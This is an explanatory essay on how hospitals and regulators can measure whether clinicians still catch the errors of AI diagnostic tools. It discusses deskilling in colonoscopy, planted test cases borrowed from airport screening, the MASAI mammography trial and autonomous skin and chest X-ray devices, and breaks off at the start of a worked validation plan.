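| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI's introduction | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower after the AI's introduction. A real fall of this size would be serious because doctors would leave more adenomas to grow.

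The date of the examination determined which patients had the AI in the second period, but no similar rule assigned patients to the first or second period. Any other change between the two periods could therefore have lowered the rate. Workload is one possible explanation. The centres recorded 795 colonoscopies in the first three months and 1,382 in the next three, a rise of 74%. When the paper came out, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that busier doctors might have found fewer adenomas even if AI had no effect. Both periods also fell during the Covid pandemic, when the mix of patients could change from month to month in ways that age and sex don't capture.

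The last row of the table shows that even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before the AI was introduced. Exposure to the AI may have lowered their unaided detection rate by six percentage points, with the AI restoring three when it was on. Or workload or looser referral criteria may have lowered the rate by six points for everyone, and the AI added three as intended. The figures fit both explanations equally well. The three-point gap between aided and unaided procedures in the second period could also be due to chance.

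Data from similar Polish hospitals without AI would have helped to choose between them. If those hospitals had seen no fall in the same months, the case against the AI would be much stronger.

The doctors may have lost effort or habit more than skill, if they lost anything. Three months seems a short time for someone who has done 2,000 procedures to forget what a polyp looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular use of AI may make clinicians less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it. A doctor used to waiting for the AI to display a box may keep waiting, without quite realising it, when the AI is off. The German laboratory study is consistent with this, since participants' eyes travelled less with the software on, but it didn't test them afterwards with the software off.

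So the study is a good reason to monitor unaided performance, but only moderate evidence that AI damages it. The Chinese trainees who practised on lung scans with an AI's help later did better without it than those who had practised alone. Beginners may gain from the same exposure that makes experts less attentive, so a manufacturer with both kinds of user would have to check each group separately.

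### Periodic sessions without the AI

A hospital can adapt the Polish design for routine monitoring by switching the device off at intervals and measuring how well clinicians perform without it. For colonoscopy, the device could be off for one list of patients a month. For a tool that drafts X-ray reports, radiologists could spend a morning writing their own.

The results are useful for assessing a department but nearly useless for assessing one doctor. A doctor with a true detection rate of 28% who does 50 colonoscopies without the AI could easily record a rate anywhere from 16% to 40% by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%, a hospital would need about 800 procedures in each period, roughly the size of the Polish study. A small hospital would have to pool its results with others or accumulate them over several years, in which case it would detect any loss long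 after it happened.

Recorded cases require far fewer readings, because everyone sees the same polyps or nodules and the organisers can choose difficult ones. They also avoid the main ethical problem with AI-free lists, which is that if the AI helps doctors find more adenomas, each patient on such a list loses some of that benefit so that the hospital can check on its staff. That is easier to justify while the benefit is uncertain, as in a trial, than once the device is standard care. Recordings are less realistic, though, especially in colonoscopy, because the doctor isn't steering the camera.

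Clinicians know when the AI is off, and on recorded cases they also know they are being tested, so they may concentrate harder than usual. A good score therefore shows that they can still judge cases unaided, but it is weak evidence of how much they use that ability when the AI is on.

For that reason, hospitals need to compare AI-free results with the share of the AI's errors that the same clinicians catch in normal use. Suppose a group of radiologists finds as many nodules without the AI as it did a year ago but catches fewer of the ones the AI leaves out of its drafts. The radiologists still have the skill but are not applying it, so the workflow or the display needs to change. If both figures have fallen, loss of skill is a more likely cause, as are fatigue and overwork, and practice without the AI may help. If unaided performance has fallen while the share of AI errors caught holds steady,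 the errors in the sample may have been too easy to catch. Without the AI-free sessions, the hospital could not tell the first two situations apart and might send radiologists for retraining they don't need.

### Studies with repeated exposure

The short experiments described earlier measure how people respond to a new tool, not to one that has been right several thousand times, so a manufacturer should be reluctant to assume their results still hold in the second year of use.

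A study of repeated exposure would randomly assign clinicians, or whole departments, to start using the device now or in six months. Both groups would take the same tests at the start and again after, say, one, three and six months. Each test would include some cases without the AI and some with it, a few of them with wrong AI outputs. The waiting group provides the comparison that the Polish study lacked, since a busy winter or a change in referrals would affect both groups. When the waiting group gets the device, the researchers can see whether the same changes follow.

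Clinicians who are tested repeatedly may remember striking cases, so researchers need several sets of equal difficulty and should vary the order in which the groups see them. After the first test, participants know that some outputs will be wrong, and they may become more careful in their daily work. Researchers can measure this effect by leaving out the intermediate tests for some participants and comparing everyone at the end. They should also keep following clinicians who stop using the device. Those who distrust it are likely to stop first, and without them the remaining group will appear to rely on it more even if no individual has changed.

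What clinicians learn about the device between tests could improve or worsen their results. A radiologist who hears within a week that the AI missed a cancer behind the heart has reason to look there next time and may get better at catching its errors, while one who never finds out sees only a long run of drafts that seemed fine. The study should record how much feedback each department gets from biopsies, later scans and colleagues, because the same device might make clinicians vigilant in one hospital and complacent in another.

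At the end, some participants could work without the device for a month and then retake the unaided test. If their detection rate has returned to its starting level, they had probably got into the habit of waiting for the AI. If it is still low, they may need retraining, and the hospital would have to consider what would happen if the software failed.

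## Planted test cases in routine work, as in airport screening

An audit of signed notes depends on the device making mistakes, which a good device rarely does. Airports have a more extreme version of this problem, because passengers' bags hardly ever contain real guns or bombs. Many airports therefore have the X-ray machine add fictional ones to the images of bags.

### How threat image projection works

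Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether the system inserted the item. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the inserted image. If the screener doesn't report an inserted item, the system records a miss.

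Airports usually add fictional items to 1% to 4% of bags, according to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. The European Union prescribes extra training for screeners whose hit rate (the share of fictional items they detect) falls below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise staff. The idea of planting test items is older than airport security, and Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspection.

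Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners over four years at one European airport. They first examined the reliability of the scores, which is the share of the variation that comes from real differences between screeners and not from chance. Reliability reached 0.7 with about 100 tests per screener, which is enough for a first indication. Decisions that affect someone's job call for at least 0.8, which took 214 tests on average.

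They then compared the scores with covert tests, in which auditors tried to get real prohibited items past the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of those items. Each standard deviation increase in a screener's hit rate on fictional items was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. No such evidence exists yet for log signals such as review time.

The system has known weaknesses. Screeners did better on fictional items than on covert tests, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that someone would find 90% of real threats. In earlier research that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners thought about a third of the images looked unrealistic. The average hit rate also rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners improved or came to recognize the images. With most screeners near the top of the scale, their scores were harder to tell apart, and reaching a reliability of 0.7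 took 189 tests in the last half-year, up from 93 in the first. The score also leaves out false alarms.

It is less certain that the tests also make screeners more vigilant. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which detection improved at airports that adopted the system compared with those that had not, and screeners said the work was more engaging. This claim is hard to check because American performance data are secret. The tests can at least show when attention slips. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018) describes a study that used them to find that screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when workload was high.

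### Why people miss rare things

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the key experiment, reported in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. The share of tools they missed was four times as high when a tool appeared in 1% of the pictures as when it appeared in 50%, according to the summary in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016). When targets are rare, people seem to stop searching sooner and to want stronger evidence before deciding that something is a target.

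Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, looked for the same effect in a working breast screening service. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the ordinary worklist of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of women with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read the same 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers.

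| | Planted in routine work | Laboratory session |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with cancer | about 1% | 50% |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women recalled | 20% | 27% |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in routine work, so those seven were not especially hard to see. The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers, but Evans and colleagues point out that readers should, if anything, have been more motivated when the patients seemed real.

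This is a strong reason to doubt that a laboratory test full of AI errors, such as the British mammography study, predicts what happens when the AI is rarely wrong. Evans and colleagues made cancers rare, not AI errors, so applying their result to clinicians who review an AI is an inference, though a reasonable one. AHRQ also expects vigilance to fall if a model is rarely wrong.

The frequency of each kind of error may matter too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an analysis of a baggage-screening game. Even with plenty of other items to find, players spotted only 27% of the items that appeared in less than 0.15% of searches, compared with 92% of those that appeared in more than 1%.

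Some of this is sensible behaviour. Suppose a radiologist feels uneasy ten times as often about wrong AI drafts as about right ones. In a laboratory where 30% of drafts are wrong, a draft that causes unease has an 81% chance of being wrong (odds of 30 to 7). In a clinic where the device is wrong once in 200 cases, the chance is about 5% (10 to 199). Overruling the draft on that feeling alone would usually be right in the laboratory but wrong in the clinic. An engaged radiologist should still look again, which takes a few seconds, so the errors most worth planting are ones that a second look would confirm.

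### A medical version

The Evans study is the closest precedent, but its planted cases tested whether radiologists found cancers. No published radiology pilot seems to have planted wrong AI outputs in live work. In cervical screening, researchers have tried to raise cytologists' vigilance by giving them bursts of abnormal samples, which contained no AI errors. Chen and Howe report that the bursts made cytologists more willing to call a sample abnormal and better at telling abnormal samples from normal ones.

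A hospital could plant at least three kinds of AI error:

| Planted error | Example | The clinician catches it by |
|---|---|---|
| False mark | A box around healthy tissue on a chest X-ray | Dismissing the box |
| Omitted finding | A draft report without the nodule that the device found | Adding the nodule |
| Altered note | A dose of 50 mg where the patient said 5 mg | Correcting the dose |

The software stores the device's true output and shows the altered one. The clinician reviews it as usual and presses "sign". The software then holds the document, records what the clinician did, reveals the test, restores the true output and asks for a fresh review. Only the version from this second review can enter the patient's record. Becker and colleagues recommend immediate feedback, especially after a miss, because a target that nobody notices cannot change anyone's sense of how common targets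 are.

The alternative is to plant a whole archived case, as Evans and colleagues did. They gave each mammogram a fictitious name, date of birth and identity number, and blocked it from official reporting. Some airport systems likewise show a stored image of a whole bag instead of adding a gun to the image of a passenger's bag. Buser and colleagues note that staff can check such images for realism beforehand, and can include harmless bags to measure false alarms. A hospital gets both benefits from archived X-rays without involving a current patient.

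Archived cases don't suit every device. A doctor can't check a draft note against a consultation they didn't attend, so a test of a note-writing tool has to alter the note from one of the doctor's own consultations. In colonoscopy, hiding the device's correct mark on a polyp during a real procedure would be indefensible, because the camera may move past the polyp before the doctor notices it.

### What 25 planted cases can show

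Suppose a radiologist meets 25 planted errors in a year and catches 20, or 80%. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a proportion, gives:

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.80, n = 25 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the centre is 0.76 and the half-width is 0.15. The interval runs from about 61% to 91%, so the result is consistent with a radiologist missing either four errors in ten or one in ten.

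Ranking doctors on such scores would do more harm than good, because doctors of equal ability can get quite different scores by chance. In a department of 20 doctors who all truly catch 80% of planted cases, about one would catch 16 or fewer out of 25, and about two would catch 23 or more. The hospital might send the first for retraining and ask the other two for advice, although all three are equally good at catching them.

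The airport data point the same way. Buser and colleagues found that a standard formula predicts how reliability changes with the number of tests:

new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the known reliability and k is the new number of tests divided by the old number. Going from 100 tests with a reliability of 0.7 to 25 tests makes k 0.25 and the new reliability 0.37. Nearly two-thirds of the variation between people's scores would then be due to chance. This is only a rough guide, because clinicians may differ from one another more or less than screeners do.

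The same data become useful when pooled across the department. If the 20 doctors together catch 400 of 500 planted errors, the interval narrows to between 76% and 83%. About 290 planted errors a year would give the department an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70% from one year to the next. As many of the 500 as possible should be different cases. If all 20 doctors see the same 25, the result depends heavily on how hard those 25 are.

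The hospital also needs a count of needless corrections, which archived cases with correct AI output can supply.

### Objections to planting errors in live work

A planted test case could harm a patient if someone takes it for a real one. Researchers quoted in AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* warn of misdiagnosis if fake images get into patient records, and an altered draft carries the same danger. Delaying the signature isn't enough to prevent this, because a radiologist may phone a surgeon about a false finding before signing, or a colleague may read the unsigned draft. A hospital would need to hide altered drafts from everyone else, exclude urgent cases, and restore the true output automatically if the clinician closes the case or the software fails. With these safeguards, archived X-rays seem safe enough for routine use. Live notes carry more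 risk, so a hospital should probably start with errors that would do little harm if someone acted on them.

Clinicians should agree to the scheme in advance but not know which cases are tests. The radiologists in the Evans study gave written consent, and airport screeners know that the system monitors them. If the scheme alters live notes, patients should know about it too.

Blame is harder to deal with, since airports use the scores against individuals. *Can radiologists learn from airport baggage screening* reports a survey of about 150 people, in which 97% said the radiologist should receive the feedback, 57% said a radiology supervisor should, and 6% said a supervisor from outside radiology should. When asked what should follow in real time, 76% chose a simple acknowledgement and 7% chose a lesson and a test. Since 25 cases a year are also too few to judge one doctor reliably, the hospital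 could show each doctor their own results and give managers only the pooled figure.

Planted errors could also make clinicians think the device is worse than it is. If the device makes 10 real errors in a radiologist's 10,000 cases and the hospital adds 25, the radiologist sees 35 errors instead of 10. In simulated breast screening with students, Chen and Howe added enough test images to raise the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of their two experiments, students found more targets, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and the students became no better at telling targets from background. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial of their scheme. Planting 25 errors in 10,000 cases is a much smaller change, but the hospital should still check whether clinicians make more needless corrections once planting begins. Clearly marking each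 planted error when it is revealed would help clinicians distinguish it from the device's own errors.

The extra errors affect the measurement too. If they keep radiologists alert, the department's catch rate will be higher than it would be without them, and it may not hold after the planting stops. That might be a reason to keep planting errors, but the benefit may be limited to the kind of error planted. Becker and colleagues had 81 students look for two letters, one of which appeared in 80% of the test pictures. In the ordinary pictures, detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be due to chance. A hospital that plants only false marks may train its radiologists to catch false marks while they continue to miss abnormalities that the device fails to mark.

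Clinicians may learn to recognise the tests, as some screeners do. Artificial images would make this easier. In a study that Diagnostic Imaging (2026) describes, 7 of 17 radiologists spotted AI-generated X-rays without any warning, and once they knew to look, their accuracy was about 75% on one set of images. Real archived images are much less likely to be recognised, and nobody in the Evans study reported recognising one. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%. They also note that when the system indicates that no fictional item is present, an airport screener may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. A radiologist who queries a real AI error and sees no test message might likewise conclude that the AI's draft was right.

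At three minutes each, 25 planted cases a year take a radiologist 75 minutes, or a department of 20 radiologists 25 hours, and someone also has to prepare and check the cases. Chen and Howe compared planting with double reading by replacing the second reader of each image with test images while keeping the workload the same. Planting did not clearly beat double reading, so a service that has two readers shouldn't give one up to make time for planted cases. *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) argues that human vigilance is unreliable and that systems should be designed to support it. If a department's catch rate is poor, changing the screen or the workload may help more than further tests.

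### Archived cases in a separate session

A hospital can avoid most of these problems by planting the errors in archived cases that clinicians read in a dedicated session. No patient is at risk, and everyone knows it is a test. The organisers can include enough errors to get a precise result in a morning, and a manufacturer can run such a session before the device is on sale.

The cost is realism, since radiologists in the Evans study missed far fewer cancers in the laboratory than in routine work.

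Planting the same AI errors in a test session and in routine work would be more informative than doing either alone, provided that different clinicians see each case or enough months pass between readings. If a department's clinicians catch 85% of the errors in the session and 80% in routine work, they are probably reviewing the output about as well as they can. If they catch 85% in the session but 50% in routine work, they can recognise the errors but often don't in a normal day. If they catch half in both, the errors may be too hard for them to see, and the manufacturer shouldn't count clinician review as a protection against errors of that kind.

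## Measuring the accuracy of clinician and AI together

A department that catches only half of the planted errors in its routine work may still have excellent results, because a good device makes few real errors. This supports the rival view that regulators should test how well clinician and AI perform together instead of measuring engagement, because patients benefit from correct decisions regardless of how much thought went into them.

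Several arguments support this view. Regulators approve drugs because patients get better, sometimes without knowing how the drugs work. A short review time is at best an unproven warning of harms such as missed cancers. Making clinicians think can also have a drawback, since people in the experiments with forcing steps and first judgements seemed to benefit less from the AI's correct advice. If a regulator rewarded visible effort, clinicians could put in more effort without missing fewer cancers.

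### Same readers, same cases

The usual evidence for an imaging aid is a multi-reader multi-case study. The organisers collect a few hundred cases with known diagnoses, typically with a much higher proportion of disease than a clinic would see. Every reader reads every case twice, once with the AI and once without, usually some weeks apart. Since the same people read the same images both times, differences in the readers' skill and the cases' difficulty largely cancel out.

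DeepHealth (2026), an imaging software company, cited a study of this kind with 16 radiologists when it announced FDA clearance of a breast ultrasound tool in July. It reports that the tool improved sensitivity by 8% and cut interpretation time by 37%. Neither figure measures how the radiologists did on the cases the software got wrong.

The result has to hold for other radiologists and other patients, so the analysis allows for variation in both. For a simple measure such as sensitivity, the uncertainty in the average gain from the AI is roughly:

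(standard error)² = reader variance / R + case variance / C + remaining variance / (R × C)

R is the number of readers and C is the number of cases. Reader variance measures how much the gain differs between readers, and case variance measures how much it differs between cases. The remaining variance includes readers' inconsistency from day to day.

Suppose 16 readers each read 100 cancers, and the three standard deviations are 4, 20 and 35 percentage points. The three terms are then 1, 4 and 0.8, which gives a standard error of 2.4 points. A measured gain of 4 points would have a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 9, so the AI may not have helped. An analyst who treated the 1,600 pairs of readings as independent would get an interval from 2 to 6 and wrongly take the gain as clear evidence that the AI helped. Doubling the number of readers would reduce the standard error only to 2.2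 points, while doubling the number of cancers would reduce it to 1.8.

This matters for engagement because the AI's errors are a small part of the case set. If the AI misses 10 of the 100 cancers, only those 10 can be used to measure how readers handle omissions, so C is 10. The standard error rises to 7 points, and recruiting more readers barely reduces it.

### Readers who add nothing

*ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, gives an example in which AI raised readers' sensitivity from 83% to 86% and their specificity from 77% to 79%, while reading time stayed about the same. The same AI, working alone, had outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists from earlier reader studies, so most of those radiologists could have improved by copying it.

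Suppose an AI finds 86 of 100 cancers by itself. Two readers each find 80 unaided, including 7 of the 14 that the AI misses. With the AI, one reader accepts its marks, looks no further and finds 86. The other finds 84 of the marked cancers and 6 of the unmarked ones, 90 in total. The readers gain 8 cancers on average, which looks very good, even though the first reader now finds none of the 14 that the AI misses and adds nothing to what the software would have found alone. The clinician in the earlier 200-case example who adopted every AI answer also added nothing.

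A manufacturer can expose this by reporting each reader's results beside those of the AI alone, separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. The study will already have collected the data for this.

### The MASAI trial

Readers in these studies know that no patient depends on their answers. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial avoided that problem by testing AI within Sweden's national screening programme, on about 106,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the trial worked.

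The image archive randomly assigned each woman's mammogram to AI-supported reading or to standard double reading, in which two radiologists read every examination without AI. The radiologists knew which group each woman was in, but the women did not. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read.

In the AI group, Transpara, the product used in the eye-tracking study described earlier, gave nearly every examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read the others. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but it hid the marks until the radiologists turned them on, which they were instructed to do only at the end of their reading.

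The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. They include cancers the readers missed and some that grew too fast for anyone to have found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported that rate in January. The interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

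| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

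The radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and recalled almost the same number of healthy women, which is better evidence than most studies of clinicians and AI offer.

The interval-cancer result is more modest than some accounts suggest. The AI group met the trial's test of being no worse, but the trial did not show that it was better. Lund University's figure of 12% fewer interval cancers is correct as a count, but the ratio of the two rates has a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit is within the 20% increase that the researchers had decided in advance to accept. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with an interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

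Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared. Many of the other 65 were probably cancers that would have surfaced later, in which case finding them early may have helped. Some may never have caused harm. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers (338 out of 420 in the AI group), so finding a harmless cancer raises it too. It is somewhat reassuring that most of the extra cancers Hernström and colleagues reported were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, and that the lowest-grade cancers confined to the ducts did not increase. Still, a regulator who cares only about outcomes has to decide which outcome to use, and MASAI does not yet show whether fewer women will die.

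### How the MASAI radiologists used the AI

Hernström and colleagues showed the radiologists the risk scores to create what they call a "beneficial bias", making them more suspicious of high-scoring examinations and less suspicious of low-scoring ones. Researchers on automation bias usually try to prevent this kind of influence, but here it was part of a procedure that seems to have worked. The gain in cancer detection was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% for the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have got used to the AI and come to trust it more. If so, growing reliance went with better results, as we would expect from a good device on the outcomes-only view.

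The recall figures are good evidence, though, that the radiologists judged the flagged cases for themselves. The software labelled 655 examinations as extra-high risk, and the radiologists had instructions to recall those women except for obvious false positives. They recalled only 38.9%, or about 255. Recalling the other 400 would have raised total recalls in the AI group by more than a third.

The trial provides no evidence about the low-scoring examinations, because a radiologist who searched the image carefully and one who glanced at it would leave the same record unless a cancer appeared later. The trial also changed several things at once (the number of readers, the scores and the marks), so its results cannot show how much the radiologists' own searching contributed.

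Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told Allegretto (*AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*) that her team is now running the same AI on the control group's mammograms to see whether the AI changed how radiologists read low-risk and high-risk examinations. The team is also reviewing the interval cancers to find out which were visible in hindsight. If radiologists shown a low score missed visible cancers more often than those who saw no score, the score probably made them less vigilant. The comparison has to account for low-scoring women having a second reader only in the control group.

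### What a good average leaves out

MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara. Version 2.1 became available for clinical use in December 2024, over a year before MASAI's interval-cancer results appeared. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 117,709 old examinations from Norway's screening programme. The new version was better overall, giving the top score to 689 of the 737 screen-detected cancers, up from 642.

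The new version also scores individual cancers differently. Among 200 interval cancers, the number with the top score hardly changed (90 with the old version, 89 with the new), but 24 cancers lost the top score and 23 others gained it. Among the cancers that screening had found, 11 lost it and 58 gained it. Under MASAI's rules, an update would have moved 35 women with cancer from two readers to one and given 81 other women with cancer a second reader, which is better on average. But a radiologist who had learned over two years where version 1.7 tended to fail would have to learn this again for the new version, and a trial of the old version can't measure how long that takes or what readers miss in the meantime.

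The accuracy measured in a study also depends on its patients. MASAI took place in one region of a country with low recall rates, used one make of mammography machine, and did not record race or ethnicity. Hernström and colleagues list these as limits on how far the results apply elsewhere.

Rare failures are even harder to detect this way. A fault in some images might make the software give a low score to one woman with cancer in every 10,000 examinations. A reader study with 100 cancers would include one or two such women, and MASAI's AI group about five. Even if radiologists missed all five, nobody could tell from the totals, because the trial's confidence interval leaves room for about 15 extra interval cancers. A radiologist who reads the image properly has some chance of catching a failure that no one foresaw, but a study's average reflects only the failures that occurred during the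 study, at the rate they occurred.

### Can monitoring fill the gap?

Someone who thinks measuring outcomes is enough could accept these points and argue that regulators should keep measuring outcomes after approval. If cancer detection does not decline after any update or in any population, clinicians' engagement may not matter. Screening programmes are well placed to check this, and early figures from routine use are encouraging. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI in Denmark's national programme. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither programme assigned women at random, so other differences may explain part of the gain.

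This is a strong reply for breast screening, but the measurement is slow. To have an 80% chance of noticing a 10% fall in a cancer detection rate of 6.4 per 1,000, a programme would need to screen about 230,000 women before the change and as many after it. Norway screens about 250,000 women a year, so the whole country would need most of a year before the change and most of a year after it, with no software update during that time. Interval cancer rates take longer to measure. The MASAI trial enrolled its last woman in December 2022 and published its interval cancer rate three years later.

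Many devices have no equivalent of a cancer registry. Nobody routinely finds out whether a drafted consultation note left out an allergy, or whether a patient with a dismissed sepsis alert would have done better with earlier treatment. For those devices, monitoring outcomes would in practice mean a hand audit like the one described earlier for signed notes, so the two approaches would produce much of the same evidence.

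### Devices that don't need a reviewer

Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* draws a more radical conclusion from the weakness of clinician review. It argues that manufacturers use the reviewing clinician as a "crutch" to move risk from their products onto users. It says the clinician is biased by the output, loses skill over time, has extra work and may be liable for the output's errors. Where review has to stay, Hardian wants the AI to work alongside the clinician without adding a separate checking step. Elsewhere, it wants manufacturers to prove that clinicians can "rely" on the output directly, which it accepts will take more evidence.

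Hardian is a consultancy that advises manufacturers, and Oxipit, one of the companies it praises, is a client. But *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), an analysis in The BMJ, also argues that clinician review shifts responsibility from developers to doctors and can't serve as a failsafe. It describes an endocrinologist who considers a thyroid nodule harmless when an AI flags it as highly suspicious. To override the AI, the endocrinologist has to document the reasons, reassure the patient and risk a lawsuit if the AI was right. Accepting the AI's assessment may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but it is much easier to defend.

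DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, assesses smartphone images of skin lesions that might be cancer. According to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, it is certified in Europe as a Class III device, the highest-risk class, and may work either as an automated tool or with a "second read" by a professional.

The trade publication Health Tech Digital reports from post-market surveillance that DERM detects 97% of cancers. It also reports a negative predictive value for melanoma of 99.8%, meaning that 998 of every 1,000 lesions DERM clears are not melanoma, compared with 98.9% for dermatologists seeing patients face to face. This comparison is weaker than it looks because negative predictive value depends on how common melanoma is. A hypothetical test that catches 90% of melanomas and correctly clears 60% of other lesions would have a negative predictive value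 of 99.8% if 1 lesion in 100 were a melanoma, and 98.9% if 6 in 100 were. To claim that either DERM or dermatologists were safer, the company would need to have both assess the same patients, or patients with the same risk.

NICE, which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use, seems to have taken a similar view of how much remains unknown. Its *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* recommends using DERM for three years while the company gathers more evidence. It asks for regular monitoring of accuracy, and for a professional to review the results of people with black or brown skin. NICE's draft guidance also called for research comparing the software with and without professional review, which would directly test whether the reviewers add anything.

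Oxipit's ChestLink, by contrast, reports chest X-rays it classifies as normal and removes them from the radiologists' list, and people regularly audit a sample. Sampling saves much work but finds rare errors slowly. Suppose such a device clears 100,000 X-rays a year and misses a serious finding in 1 in 1,000 of them. Auditors who check 1% of the cleared X-rays will find one miss on average, and have a 37% chance of finding none. They would need to check about 3,000 and find no misses to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 1,000. Because an audit happens after the report has gone out, it helps later patients more than those whose serious findings the device missed.

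### The case for keeping the clinician

In some tasks, clinicians working with AI detect more than AI alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, while AI alone found 2% fewer. Both results met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists, so the result for AI alone also supports autonomous use. But the difference between the two results suggests that removing the remaining radiologist would cause a screening service to miss some cancers.

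Clinicians also have information that is unavailable to software that reads only the image, such as a patient's report of a lump. In MASAI's AI group, 169 of the 1,110 recalls were for symptoms that the women had reported.

Reviewers may question a machine more readily than a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the correct decision when a wrong first opinion came from AI as when it came from a person. But final accuracy was lower with AI as the first reader, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers had set. This is a good reason to want evidence of both checking and final accuracy, and not to approve a device just because its users seem alert.

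### When engagement has to be shown

How much evidence of engagement a manufacturer should provide depends mostly on what it assumes about clinicians in its safety case. Suppose a device drafts 10,000 chest X-ray reports and omits a serious finding from 50 of them. The manufacturer assumes that radiologists will catch 80% of these omissions, which leaves 10 patients at risk. If radiologists actually catch 30%, 35 patients are at risk. The share of correct final reports differs between the two cases by only a quarter of a percentage point, too little for most accuracy studies to detect. A manufacturer that relies on the 80% figure should therefore have to demonstrate it in a test with enough wrong outputs to measure how many radiologists catch.

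A manufacturer that does not claim that a reviewer will catch the software's errors does not need to provide this evidence. Instead, it has to show that 50 omissions in 10,000 are acceptable, or reduce them. This standard is harder for the software to meet, and probably more honest where the clinician has no time to review properly.

Whether clinicians catch the AI's errors is itself an outcome, so the outcomes-only view needs less correction than it seems to. A regulator will learn most of what matters by asking for clinicians' accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. Clinicians' first judgements and eye tracking help the regulator explain a poor result and judge whether a good one will hold after the AI is next updated.

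Both standards can apply to one product. When DERM works alone, its manufacturer has to defend only the software's accuracy. For people with black or brown skin, NICE is relying on a professional to review the result, so someone should measure how many of DERM's errors those professionals catch in these patients.

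## A worked validation plan for one device

A manufacturer that relies on radiologists to catch its software's errors can work out in advance what evidence it would need. The device in this plan, its performance figures and its thresholds are all invented. When a radiologist opens a chest X-ray, the software draws a box around each possible lung nodule, a small round spot that is sometimes an early cancer. It also drafts a sentence for the report, such as "9 mm nodule, left upper lobe" or "no nodule seen", which the radiologist confirms or changes.

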